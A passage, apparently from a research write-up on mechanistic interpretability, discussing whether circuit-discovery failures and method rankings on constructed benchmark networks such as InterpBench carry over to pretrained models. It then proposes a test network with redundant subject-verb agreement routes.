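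There is some evidence that failures in built networks carry over to pretrained ones. Geng and colleagues found that the worse circuit could score higher on faithfulness in both kinds of network, and that in both this sometimes happened far more often with zero ablation. It is less clear whether rankings of methods carry over, because the comparison whose results for ACDC differed from InterpBench's relied partly on circuits that may be wrong. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes both built and pretrained networks, so it could show whether the same methods do well on both.

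Researchers can also build test networks with difficulties that existing ones lack. For subject-verb agreement, they could train a small transformer with two known routes from "farmer" to the verb, where the second takes over only when the first fails. They could then check whether their method finds both routes before trying it on BERT.
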